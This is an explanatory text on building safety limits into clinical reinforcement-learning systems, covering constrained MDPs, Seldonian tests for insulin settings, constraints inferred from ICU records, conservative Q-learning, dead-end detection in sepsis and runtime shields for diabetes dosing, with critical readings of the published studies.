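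An alert that catches 45 of 50 cases may not catch 90% of cases in general. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 79% to 96%. The problem is worse if the developer chose the threshold on these same patients, by lowering it until the alert caught the 45th case. A threshold chosen this way has about a 38% chance of catching at least 90% of cases in the long run.

To be 95% sure of meeting the floor, the developer would have to lower the threshold until the alert caught 49 of the 50, and accept the extra false alarms. The safety margin can be smaller with a larger sample. With 300 cases, catching 279 (93%) would be enough, but if one patient in 20 has sepsis, finding that many cases takes the records of about 6,000 patients.

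### Building a direction into a risk model

A developer can build some requirements into a model's structure so that the model cannot break them. One example is the requirement that the estimated risk of septic shock must not fall when lactate rises. Mathematicians call such a model monotonic in lactate.

The way to stop a model from lowering a patient's predicted risk as lactate rises depends on the type of model. Some models multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results, so the developer only has to forbid a negative weight for lactate. A decision tree repeatedly splits patients into groups, and its training can reject any split that gives the group with higher lactate a lower risk, then apply the same restriction to all later splits. In a neural network, the developer can make every weight between lactate and the output zero or positive, for example by training a number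 v and using v² as the weight. The functions between the layers must also never decrease.

Suppose 18 of 100 patients with lactate between 4 and 6 went into shock (18%), but only 6 of 40 with lactate above 6 did (15%), perhaps because doctors treated the second group sooner. An unrestricted model would learn that very high lactate is slightly safer. A simple monotonic method merges the two groups and gives both a risk of 24 in 140, or 17%. This fits the records slightly less well but removes a pattern that could lead staff to neglect the patients with the highest lactate.

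Some measurements, such as potassium, are dangerous when either too high or too low. The developer can replace such a measurement with two inputs, one for how far it is above the normal range and one for how far it is below, and require that the estimated risk not fall when either input rises.

If a model is built so that its estimate never falls when lactate rises, that property holds for every future patient, unlike the 90% floor, because it follows from the model's arithmetic. But it guarantees very little else, since a model that ignores lactate also meets the requirement.

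### A limit on a dosing policy

A dosing policy makes a series of decisions, so a limit on harm has to cover what follows from all of them. The usual way to write this is a constrained Markov decision process. It has the same states, actions and rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning, and adds a cost c for harm at each step and a limit L on the total:

Maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ L

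E is the average over patients and random outcomes. If c is 1 when a patient has an episode of low blood sugar and 0 otherwise, the second sum is the average number of episodes per patient. The version that Wachi and colleagues describe as one of the most popular also discounts later values of c. A developer should be wary of this discounting, because it makes a late episode count for less than an early one.

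Most algorithms cannot search directly among the policies that meet the limit, because nobody knows in advance which ones do. A common solution is to subtract a penalty λ for each unit of cost and let training adjust λ, which is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy using the reward r − λc.
2. Estimate the policy's average cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above L, and lower it if the cost is below L, but never to less than zero.

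The multiplier λ serves the same purpose as the fixed 30-point penalty that Festor and colleagues used, but the developer sets the limit L and training determines λ.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, explain why the limit L is easier to choose than a penalty. A limit is in units that the user understands, but the right size for a penalty depends on how the reward and the harm are related in the data. Their example is a program that predicts the ability of invented job applicants and must not misjudge two groups too differently. With half the right penalty, the program far exceeded the limit, and with twice the right penalty, it kept to the limit but lost more accuracy than the limit required. The researchers could find the right penalty only because they had invented the applicants and could generate as many as they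 liked.

### Two insulin doses and a 3% limit

Suppose a policy can choose between two insulin doses for a group of identical patients. The aggressive dose has a benefit of 10 and an 8% risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The cautious dose has a benefit of 7 and a 1% risk. The limit on the average risk is 3%.

If a share p of patients gets the aggressive dose, the average risk is 8p + 1(1 − p) per cent. This equals 3 per cent when p = 2/7, so the best policy gives the aggressive dose to two in seven patients, and the average benefit is 7.86. The multiplier λ is the penalty per episode at which the two doses score the same. The aggressive dose adds 3 points of benefit and 0.07 episodes per patient, so λ = 3/0.07, or about 43.

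| Penalty per episode | Score of aggressive dose | Score of cautious dose | Patients who get the aggressive dose | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.80 | 6.60 | All | 8% |
| 42.86 | 6.57 | 6.57 | Any share | 1% to 8% |
| 45 | 6.40 | 6.55 | None | 1% |

The multiplier also measures how much raising the limit would increase the average benefit. Raising it from 3% to 4% would add 0.43, and doctors could discuss whether that is worth one more episode per 100 patients.

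No fixed penalty reliably produces a risk of 3%, because a small change in the penalty around 43 switches every patient from one dose to the other. The same switching can happen during training. Suppose the penalty λ starts at 40 and, after each round, training adds 40 times the amount by which the risk exceeds the limit. The policy begins with the aggressive dose, so λ rises by 2 per round, to 42 and then 44. At 44 the policy switches to the cautious dose, and λ falls by 0.8 per round until it switches back.

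Over many rounds of training, the policy chooses the aggressive dose two-sevenths of the time, so its average risk is 3%. But in any single round it gives every patient the same dose. If the developer stops training and saves the latest version, every patient might get the aggressive dose, which has an 8% risk, even though a graph of the average risk during training would show that the policy met the limit.

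### What an average limit allows

Even the best policy in this example treats some patients in a way that is hard to defend. Of 700 patients, 200 get the aggressive dose, and 16 of them have an episode. The other 500 get the cautious dose, and five of them have an episode. The total is 21, exactly 3%, but 200 people face an 8% risk when no medical reason distinguishes them from the rest.

A limit on average risk can hide harm to one group of patients. If a tenth of the patients are frail and have a 21% risk on the recommended dose, and the others have a 1% risk, the average is 3%. The developer can set a separate limit for frail patients, but only if someone has thought of that group and the records identify it.

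A stricter limit applies to each decision for each patient. It rules out the aggressive dose, and the average benefit falls from 7.86 to 7. One of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues list is less strict. It requires the expected cost to stay under a limit at every time step, so a policy cannot make up for a dangerous first day with a safe second one. But it still averages over patients at each step, so it would allow the same split of two in seven.

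A limit on the risk from each dose also allows risk to build up. If a patient receives 18 doses with a 3% risk each, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one episode is 42%. Doctors who want to keep the risk over the whole course below 3% can divide 3% by the number of doses, which gives a limit of about 0.17% per dose. This limit is always strict enough, because the chance of at least one episode is never greater than the sum of the separate risks.

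| Where the 3% limit applies | What happens in the two-dose example |
|---|---|
| Average over patients | Two in seven get the aggressive dose |
| Every dose for every patient | Everyone gets the cautious dose |
| Each patient's whole course of 18 doses | Neither dose is acceptable, since even the cautious one adds up to about 17% |

The strictest kind of limit must hold with certainty. Neither dose could meet a requirement that low blood sugar never occurs, and a policy that could meet it might have to withhold insulin, which is also dangerous. Such limits work better for things the software controls completely, such as the recommended dose, than for what happens in the patient's body.

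*Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy and Doyle, 2022) describes software that applies a limit to each dose for each patient. The software recommends insulin doses for meals in type 1 diabetes and learns from each patient's response to earlier doses. For every possible dose, it predicts how low the patient's blood sugar will go and how uncertain that prediction is. It recommends only doses for which the prediction, minus a margin for the uncertainty, stays above 70 milligrams per decilitre. The margin is wide at first and shrinks as the software observes more meals.

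Krishnamoorthy and Doyle tested the software on ten simulated adults who ate three meals a day for three weeks. Blood sugar fell just below 70 mg/dL five times and never reached the severe level, below 54. The overall rate was 0.8% of 630 meals, but one patient had three of the episodes and another had two, so their individual rates were about 5% and 3%. When the software classifies no dose as safe, it recommends no insulin. The researchers treat this as safe but less than ideal. However, it is safe only with respect to low blood sugar, because a person with type 1 diabetes who repeatedly goes without insulin at meals will have dangerously high levels.

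### Guideline rules in type 2 diabetes

The Singapore diabetes study by Nambiar and colleagues was an early attempt to combine reinforcement learning with strict medical rules on a large scale. It used data from 1,302,461 visits by 71,863 patients and described each patient's condition with 55 measurements. The reward was +1 if long-term blood sugar was on target at the next visit, −2 for an episode of low blood sugar, and −4 for a complication or death.

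The researchers wrote the problem with a separate limit for each of their four rules and set every limit to zero. They then found that they did not need a multiplier, because each rule depends only on the patient's current record, so a filter that leaves only the permitted options was enough. Such a filter works for limits on the decision itself, but it would not work for a limit on episodes of low blood sugar, because the record does not show in advance which choice will cause one.

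They also measured how often each policy followed the rules without this filter. One algorithm was a standard form of Q-learning. The other, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of treatments that doctors rarely chose for similar patients.

| Rule | Doctors | Conservative Q-learning | Standard Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not start metformin if eGFR is below 30 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 90.0% |
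| Do not start an SGLT2 inhibitor if eGFR is below 45 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 88.1% |
| Do not start a GLP-1 drug after pancreatitis | 100.0% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| Do not start a sulphonylurea in patients over 70 | 98.1% | 98.7% | 93.1% |

The conservative algorithm followed the rules without being given them, because it stayed close to the records of doctors who followed them. Its choices matched the doctors' at 62.5% of visits, compared with 1.5% for the standard algorithm. Staying close to the records can therefore keep a policy within rules that doctors already follow, but it also preserves the doctors' mistakes. When patients' blood sugar was above target, the doctors intensified treatment at only 40% of visits, and the conservative policy did so at 38%.

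To encourage more active treatment, the researchers trained another version on data in which every treatment appeared equally often. This version intensified treatment at 76% of these visits, but its compliance with the sulphonylurea rule dropped from 98.7% to 93.1%. With the filter on, it could not break any of the rules and intensified treatment at 69% of the visits. The filter matters most for a policy like this one, which departs from what doctors usually do.

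### Limiting lactate in sepsis

In sepsis, Wang and colleagues (2026) require a chosen probability that blood lactate stays at or below 8.5 millimoles per litre throughout treatment. A filter on single decisions cannot guarantee a limit on an outcome like this. Their policy chooses the treatment and when staff should next check the patient, up to a maximum number of checks.

Dividing the permitted risk among the checks turns a limit on the whole course into a rule for each check. If lactate may exceed the limit in 5% of patients and there are at most eight checks, the chance of breaking the stricter per-check rule at any one check must be no more than 5%/(2 × 8), or about 0.3%. The factor of two leaves room for unexpectedly large changes between checks.

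The team tested eight algorithms on a simulated patient. The simulator was a neural network fitted to one representative patient in the MIMIC-III database, with random variation added. Each algorithm had 500 test runs, and the main measure of safety was whether lactate stayed within the limit after hour 20. Half of the algorithms trained with the limit and half without it. Half chose when to check the patient and half checked at fixed intervals. These are the results for two of the limited algorithms and two of the others:

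| Training | Checks | Runs within the limit | Average lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the limit (CPO) | Chosen by the policy | 100% | 6.2 |
| With the limit (CPO) | At fixed intervals | 0.6% | 8.5 |
| Without the limit (SAC) | Chosen by the policy | 25.8% | 6.6 |
| Without the limit (SAC) | At fixed intervals | 0% | 8.2 |

Constrained training does not always produce a policy that meets its constraint. In the second row, the algorithm returned a policy that broke the limit almost every time. Perhaps no policy could have met the limit with checks at fixed intervals, or perhaps training failed to find one.

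Policies that stay within the limit can also differ widely in how they treat patients. PCPO, another algorithm with flexible checks, stayed within the limit in 99.6% of runs, and its safety figures were almost the same as those of the algorithm in the first row. But on a measure of how often a policy intensifies treatment when it should, PCPO scored only 16%, while the algorithm in the first row scored 88%.

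These results are weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform on real patients. The algorithms learned by trying treatments in the simulator, which represents one person, rather than from past records. For numerical stability, the team also replaced the safety margin in its theory with a fixed one, so the mathematical guarantee does not fully cover the tested policies. The limit is also so lenient that a patient could be gravely ill for the whole course without exceeding it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intensive-care doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal, and that values above 4 are associated with a much higher risk of death.

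### Algorithms that can return no solution

Thomas and colleagues offer a way to avoid ending up with a policy that breaks its limit. Their algorithms test the policy before returning it, and return "No Solution Found" if it fails. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, and later presented the idea in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The formal requirement is

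Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm a produces from the data, and g is the amount by which the policy's true harm exceeds the limit. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm must have at most a 5% chance of returning an unsafe policy because its data were misleading. This chance is separate from the share of patients harmed by a policy that passes, which may be more or less than 5%, depending on the limit.

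Insulin treatment shows how this works. UMass Amherst quotes Philip Thomas's plain version of the limit: "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia", or low blood sugar. Suppose a person has 1,000 days of records and had low blood sugar on 10% of those days. The algorithm would proceed like this:

1. Set aside 800 days for the safety test.
2. Use the other 200 days to find the insulin settings that promise the most benefit and seem likely to pass.
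3. Use the 800 days to calculate an upper bound on how often low blood sugar would occur with these settings. The true rate should be above the bound at most 5% of the time.
4. If the bound is 10% or less, return the new settings. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found", and the person keeps the current settings.

The algorithm must not use the 800 days in the second step, for the same reason that developers test a model on cases kept out of training.

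### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on one simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. People with this disease often work out their mealtime insulin from a formula:

Dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

A doctor chooses the two settings, CF and CR, for each person and adjusts them every few months. For example, if CF is 12 and CR is 10, a person whose blood sugar is 60 above target and whose meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate needs a dose of 60/12 + 60/10 = 11 units. A lower CR gives more insulin. In the experiment, the doctor allowed a CR from 8.5 to 11 and a CF from 10 to 15, and the simulated person used random settings from these ranges each day. Settings with CR near 8.5 often caused low blood sugar.

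This version of the algorithm had only 27 candidates, each covering a quarter of the doctor's range, and tested all of them on the same days without setting data aside. If 27 unsafe candidates each had a 5% chance of passing, and the tests were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one passed. The algorithm therefore divided the permitted 5% among 28 calculations, one for each candidate and one for the doctor's original range, so that each had to hold with 99.8% confidence.

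The researchers repeated the experiment 200 times and compared the Seldonian algorithm with an ordinary one whose reward included a penalty for low blood sugar. The ordinary algorithm often chose settings that made low blood sugar worse, while the Seldonian algorithm never did. The Seldonian algorithm could improve on the doctor's settings with three to six months of data, and sometimes with only one month.

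The guarantee covers only the harm that the researchers defined. Their measure gave points to any reading below 6 millimoles per litre, in proportion to the square of its distance from 6. A healthy reading of 5 scored 0.2 and a dangerous reading of 3 scored 1.8. New settings that replaced nine readings of 5 with one reading of 3 could therefore pass the test. A doctor who helped define the measure would probably have started counting at a lower level.

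### The cost in data

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how strict the test is. Suppose the candidate settings in the 1,000-day example lead to low blood sugar on 8% of the 800 test days, compared with a limit of 10%. One strict method, Hoeffding's inequality, is valid whatever the pattern of the data, as long as the days are independent. It gives an upper bound of

8% + √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 800)) = 8% + 4.3% = 12.3%

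This is above 10%, so the algorithm returns no solution. Student's t-test, an approximate method that assumes averages follow a bell curve, gives a bound of about 9.6%, so the candidate passes. If the rate stayed at 8%, the strict method would need about 3,750 test days, or more than ten years of records, and the t-test would need about 500.

The gap was even wider in Thomas and colleagues' example with job applicants. The strict version needed about 500,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, and the approximate version needed about 1,500. Thomas and colleagues recommend approximate tests when data are scarce, and used one in the insulin experiment. The confidence level of such a test is also approximate, and it is least reliable when the harm is rare, because a few bad days can change the average a lot.

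These calculations assume that the person used the new settings on every test day. But the records come from the old settings, so only days on which the old and new settings would overlap are useful. In the insulin experiment, each candidate covered a quarter of the doctor's range, so six months of records contained only about 45 useful days for each.

"No Solution Found" is an acceptable output if patients already have a reasonable treatment to fall back on, as they usually do in medicine. But an algorithm that always returns this also meets the formal requirement, so developers should report how often theirs finds a solution.

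Such a test would be hardest for hospitals to run when the harm is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a harm affects fewer than one in 1,000 patients, a developer needs about 3,000 test patients, even if none of them suffers it. The AI Clinician's developers had 17,083 admissions to learn from, but the test could have counted only patients whose doctors had given doses similar to those the system recommended.

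## Inferring limits from past treatment

Constrained training works only if someone can state the limit, and doctors sometimes cannot. An intensive care doctor may avoid some combinations of fluid and vasopressor in certain patients without being able to say exactly where the limit is. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to infer such limits from records of what doctors did.

### How the inference works

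The method assumes that doctors pursue a known goal, such as less organ failure, as well as they can without crossing some unstated limits. If a treatment would score well on that goal and doctors still avoid it, the method infers that it carries a hidden cost. Training alternates between two steps, which *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), a control engineering paper, sets out in general form:

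1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current estimate of the hidden cost.
2. Compare the policy's behaviour with the experts' behaviour, and put a cost on whatever best separates the two.

Many versions also assume that the probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so experts usually, but not always, pick the better option. Suppose two treatments have the same reward and doctors chose the first one 20 times out of 20. Without a hidden limit, the chance of this is about one in a million, so the method classifies the second treatment as forbidden. If the second treatment's reward were 3 points lower, doctors would choose it only about 5% of the time even without a limit. The chance that they would avoid it 20 times in a row would then be 38%, so the same record would be little evidence of a limit.

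The conclusion therefore depends on the assumed reward. If the reward leaves out something doctors care about, such as a patient's comfort, ordinary preferences will look like prohibitions.

### Using the patient's history

*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) adapts the method to hospital records. Earlier versions used only the patient's current state, but doctors may treat two patients with identical readings differently if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. The new version processes the whole sequence of states and doses with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. An extra layer gives more weight to the most important moments.

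Step 1 normally requires trying the policy out, which is impossible with patients. Fang and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate the doctors and predict how patients would respond, then gave it an unrealistically high reward as a target. The model generated new treatment sequences, some with doses that did not suit the patient's condition. The team labelled all the generated sequences as violations and trained the cost to be high on them and low on the doctors' records. A treatment that was better than the doctors' would also be labelled a violation.

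For sepsis, the team used 14,313 patients from MIMIC-III for training and 6,275 for validation, with a reward based on the organ-failure score. Doses are in micrograms per kg per minute:

| | Doctors | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Handwritten limits | Inferred limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Change in dose above 0.75 | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
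| Highest dose recommended | – | – | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The last row shows why there are zeros above it. Fang and colleagues criticise the handwritten limits because those limits produced a policy that gives almost no vasopressor. But they also describe doses of 0.1 to 0.2 as typical, so the policy with inferred limits never gives a dose above the bottom of that range. It would give a patient in deep shock far too little, and counting high doses cannot detect that error.

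The paper also reports a typical gap of 1.13 between the policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors' doses, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. A policy with a maximum dose of 0.11 could have a gap of at most 0.43, so the 1.13 gap and the 0.11 maximum cannot describe the same policy on the same scale.

The paper also reports an 8.85-point improvement on a measure related to survival. The team took equal numbers of patients who lived and died, picked the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's, and calculated the percentage who had survived. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 51.15%, and the new system scored 60.00%. The same sequence-based system scored 58.90% without any limits, so the inferred limits added only about one point. The measure also favours policies that recommend low doses, because doctors tend to give low doses to patients who are less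 ill.

The inferred cost was higher in patients who died and rose with organ failure and lactate. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the cost captures unsafe decisions, but it may mostly reflect how ill a patient is. They acknowledge that their method assumes the doctors' decisions were optimal, which may not be true.

### Doctors with different priorities

One doctor may prefer to give more fluid and another to start a vasopressor earlier, and a method that treats them as a single expert could wrongly infer a limit from a preference. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) sort the experts into groups by apparent preference and look for limits that all the groups share.

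Shah and colleagues tested whether their method could infer forbidden squares from the paths of simulated travellers crossing a small grid. Some travellers preferred grass and others rock, and none could enter water. Over 50 runs, the method found about 96% of the water squares, but about 13% of the squares it marked as forbidden were open ground that no traveller had crossed. The researchers could count these errors because they had placed the water themselves, whereas hospital records don't include a list of the true limits to check against. They suggest cancer treatment as a future use.

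### Discouraging rarely seen treatments

A more modest aim is to keep recommendations close to what the records cover, without claiming that everything else is dangerous. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains why this is necessary. If doctors never gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the system can only guess its value, and it cannot correct that guess while learning offline. Because the policy picks the dose with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick doses whose value is most overestimated.

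Conservative Q-learning, which Nambiar and colleagues used for diabetes, counters this with an extra term in the training loss:

Loss = (error in Q)² + β × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, doctor's action)]

The sum runs over all available actions, and β sets the strength of the term. The bracket shrinks as the estimate for the doctor's action rises above the others, so training raises that estimate and lowers the others. Suppose doctors gave one group of patients dose A 95 times and dose B five times, and both doses have a Q of 5. The extra term raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimate for B by equal amounts, even if all five patients on B did well.

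Zhang, Liang and colleagues used this method to choose daily steroid doses in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026). They trained a policy on patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and then applied it to 372 patients in a database from other hospitals. On the first day in MIMIC-IV, the policy gave steroids to 55% of patients and the doctors to 63%. In the other database, the figures were 22% and 47%. A policy that stays close to one hospital's practice can evidently still differ from practice elsewhere.

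The conservative training did not make the reported values believable either. The team estimated a value of 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for the doctors in MIMIC-IV. Survival scored +1 and death −1, and 38.6% of patients died, so these scores average 0.23. Small bonuses for daily improvement could add at most 1.05 over seven days, so the doctors' true value cannot be much above 1.3. Zhang and colleagues also caution that conservative Q-learning does not remove confounding.

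### Rare does not mean harmful

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured how little the records reveal about unusual treatments. They studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive care unit that other researchers had built from MIMIC-III. It has 17,825 combinations of patient state and treatment, but only 2,238 of them (13%) occur often enough in the records to estimate what happens next. For the rest, the simulator has to rely on an assumption:

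| Assumption about rarely recorded treatments | Survival under doctors' policy | Survival under conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| They always lead to death | 42% | 76% |
| They work as well as the average common treatment for that state | 78% | 78% |
| They always lead to survival | 89% | 80% |

The range is narrow for conservative Q-learning because its policy uses a rarely recorded treatment in only 3.6% of simulated stays, compared with 47.6% for the doctors' policy. Staying close to the records therefore makes a policy easier to judge, but the data cannot show whether it is better than the doctors' policy. Staying close to the records may also rule out unusual treatments that some patients need. Alif and colleagues call this possibility "hidden benefit", and one of their simulations includes a doctor who rarely gives vasopressors even though they can help.

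### Restricting patient states as well

Conservative Q-learning discourages unusual doses, but a series of familiar doses can still bring a patient into a condition that the records barely cover. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, restrict states and doses together. They write the task as a constrained Markov decision process with two kinds of limit:

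Maximise E[Σ γʰ r(sₕ, aₕ)]
subject to E[Σ γʰ g(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ G
and E[Σ γʰ cⱼ(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ Cⱼ for each medical limit j

Here h counts the steps of treatment. The function g, which the team calls the guardian, is a classifier that equals 0 if the records cover the combination of state and dose, and 1 if they do not. To build it, the team estimates how densely the recorded cases cluster around each combination, then sets a density threshold that excludes a small share of the cases. Any combination below the threshold counts as not covered. G is the limit on how much time the policy may spend in such combinations.

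The medical limits require oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kg of body weight per hour. They can rule out harmful treatment that was common in the records, which the guardian cannot do because such treatment lies well inside its boundary. But like other limits on an expected total, they allow some patients to fall below these levels.

The paper proves that the guardian's boundary is reliable given enough records, but the proof is for a different type of boundary from the one in the experiment. The printed formula also requires only 13 records for 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, which is far too few to outline a region with 15 dimensions (13 patient measurements and two doses).

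Yan and colleagues tested the approach on 18,923 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They also added the guardian to conservative Q-learning:

| | Conservative Q-learning | The same with a guardian | Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations close to the doctor's dose | 79% | 91% | 55% |
| Treatment stepped up when oxygen or urine output was low | 13% | 31% | 45% |
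| Estimated mortality (usual care: 6.32%) | 4.86% | 5.53% | 1.38% |

Without the guardian, the algorithm in the last column almost never recommended a dose close to the doctor's, and its vasopressor doses changed about 12 times as much from step to step.

The 78% reduction that the paper reports, from 6.32% to 1.38%, is in estimated mortality, and no patient received the treatment. The team tested the policy on patients simulated by a model that predicts the next state from similar past cases, and trained it in the same type of model. A policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors would therefore also do well in the test. Confounding in the records affects both the training and the test.

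Another weakness is that the 13 measurements used to describe a patient include oxygen levels, urine output and age, but not blood pressure. The policy cannot distinguish a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 50 from one with a pressure of 100 if their other measurements are the same. It also could not detect the four unsafe scenarios that doctors defined for the AI Clinician, because all four depend on blood pressure.

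### Learning from patients who died

Researchers can also use outcomes to infer which treatments to avoid. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They try to identify treatments that lead to dead ends, and argue that this takes less data than finding the best treatment. They also object to keeping policies close to the recorded treatment, which may have been poor.

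Their system trains two networks. In one, death scores −1 and everything else 0, with no discount. The resulting value, Q_D, is between −1 and 0. A Q_D of −0.8 means that the patient has at least an 80% chance of dying after this treatment, even with the best possible care from then on. The other network scores recovery as +1 and serves as a check. The safety rule for a policy is

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

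where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing treatment a in state s. If Q_D is −0.8, the policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time. Few doctors would accept even that if a safer option existed. For the sepsis experiment, the team used a simpler test and flagged a treatment if Q_D was −0.25 or lower and the recovery network's value was 0.75 or lower.

The data covered 19,611 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. In the test group, the system flagged 12% of the treatments that patients received 24 hours before they died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. If these rates apply to all 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, the system would make about 34 correct flags and 16 false ones.

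The estimates typically began to worsen four to eight hours before the first flag, when the system still rated other treatments as safer. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the treatments chosen may have contributed to the decline. But doctors may have chosen the flagged treatments because they saw patients getting worse. Also, some records end when staff withdraw treatment rather than at death. The team did not test the system on another hospital's data or ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

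In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) made the system more cautious. Their version judges a treatment by the average of its worst outcomes and adds the penalty from conservative Q-learning. It gave warnings ten hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20%.

### When habit looks like a safety rule

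Doctors avoid treatments for many reasons besides danger. A drug may be expensive or out of stock, or a department may have always done things another way. Killian and colleagues mention insurance status as one influence on recorded treatment that may be missing from the data.

Common practice can also be unsafe, and a method that learns limits from doctors' choices is unlikely to forbid something they often do, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated. Written rules can improve on practice. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, a policy trained with guideline rules and a fuller description of each patient broke those rules 5.3% of the time, less often than the doctors did.

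Here are four decisions from an invented hospital. In each case, the assumed reward favoured the treatment and doctors had 200 opportunities to give it:

| Treatment | Times given | Inferred rule | What the doctors say when asked | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dose noradrenaline when blood pressure is already high | 0 | Forbidden | It could cause a stroke | Keep the rule, with an override for some brain haemorrhages |
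| Vasopressin as a second vasopressor | 0 | Forbidden | The pharmacy stopped stocking it because of the price | Delete the rule |
| Noradrenaline before a central line is in place | 0 | Forbidden | "We always wait for the line"; other hospitals start through an arm vein | Delete the rule, and reconsider the habit |
| Large volumes of fluid for an overloaded patient who produces little urine | 90 | Allowed | It is routine, but it may do harm | Write a new rule |

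The three forbidden treatments look the same in the records, because each has a count of zero. A policy trained on the inferred rules would never recommend vasopressin, even at a hospital that stocks it. Testing the policy on other patients from the same hospital would not expose the mistake, since their doctors had no vasopressin either. Researchers could find it by checking records from a hospital that uses the drug, or by showing a doctor the rule beside a few real cases and asking, "Would you object to this treatment if it were free and on the shelf?"

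The fluid problem is harder to catch because it produces no inferred rule, so reviewers who receive only the list of forbidden treatments will miss it. They also need to examine the treatments doctors give often, perhaps starting with those that a dead-end analysis flags.

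## Blocking unsafe advice at the point of use

Penalties, limits and inferred rules all act during training, so they reflect the patients in the training data. A policy that stays within its limits for those patients can exceed them for others who respond differently. This difference is an example of distribution shift. Suppose a policy has learned from one person with diabetes, whose blood sugar falls by 30 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. At 180 mg/dL it recommends three units, which lowers this person's blood sugar to 90. In someone whose blood sugar falls by 50 per unit, the same dose would lower it to 30, which is low enough to cause a seizure.

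A shield is a check that runs when the system is used and blocks or discourages unsafe recommendations. The simplest shields, like the filter Nambiar and colleagues put on their diabetes policies, apply fixed rules. Others predict how each option would affect the current patient.

### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measures how well limits learned in training hold for new patients and how much a shield helps. Its simulator contains ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults, and can give each one type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, or type 2 without one. Every five minutes, a policy can recommend a dose of fast-acting insulin, some carbohydrate, both or neither.

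The team trained policies with eight algorithms that maximise a reward subject to a limit on harm. With three types of diabetes and three age groups, this made 72 combinations. Each policy learned from one virtual patient, then advised the other nine in the same age group for seven simulated days. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

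Seven of the algorithms kept blood sugar in range 83% to 89% of the time in the patients they were trained on, but only 74% to 78% of the time in new patients. A drop of ten percentage points means nearly two and a half fewer hours in range each day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept blood sugar in range only 37% of the time even in its training patients, so it had never learned to control it.

Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient because data on individual patients are scarce. This is an extreme case, and a policy trained on hundreds of varied patients would probably lose less.

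### How the shield works

The team's shield uses a neural network to forecast blood sugar for the next two hours from the patient's recent readings, insulin and meals. The network has learned several patterns of change, and it combines them using weights fitted to the patient's own data. What the shield does depends on the current blood sugar:

| Blood sugar now (mg/dL) | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Favour 15 grams of carbohydrate and penalise every insulin dose, without a forecast |
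| 60 to just under 80 | Make no forecast |
| 80 or above | Forecast the result of the policy's likeliest insulin doses, each with every meal size, and penalise any option that takes blood sugar below 80 or too close to 180 |

Between 70 and 180, the shield also penalises every insulin dose above the smallest, whatever the forecast.

Kwon and colleagues switched the forecast off between 60 and 80 because small errors there made the shield overreact, for instance by repeatedly recommending carbohydrate. Another reason is that the forecast period includes the present moment. If a patient is already at 75, every option fails the test of staying above 80, so the test cannot separate good options from bad ones.

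This leaves a gap where a patient's glucose may be falling towards a dangerous level. The simulator partly fills it with a separate rule that blocks insulin when glucose is below 70. A hospital that copied the shield without this rule would have no firm block on insulin when glucose is between 60 and 70.

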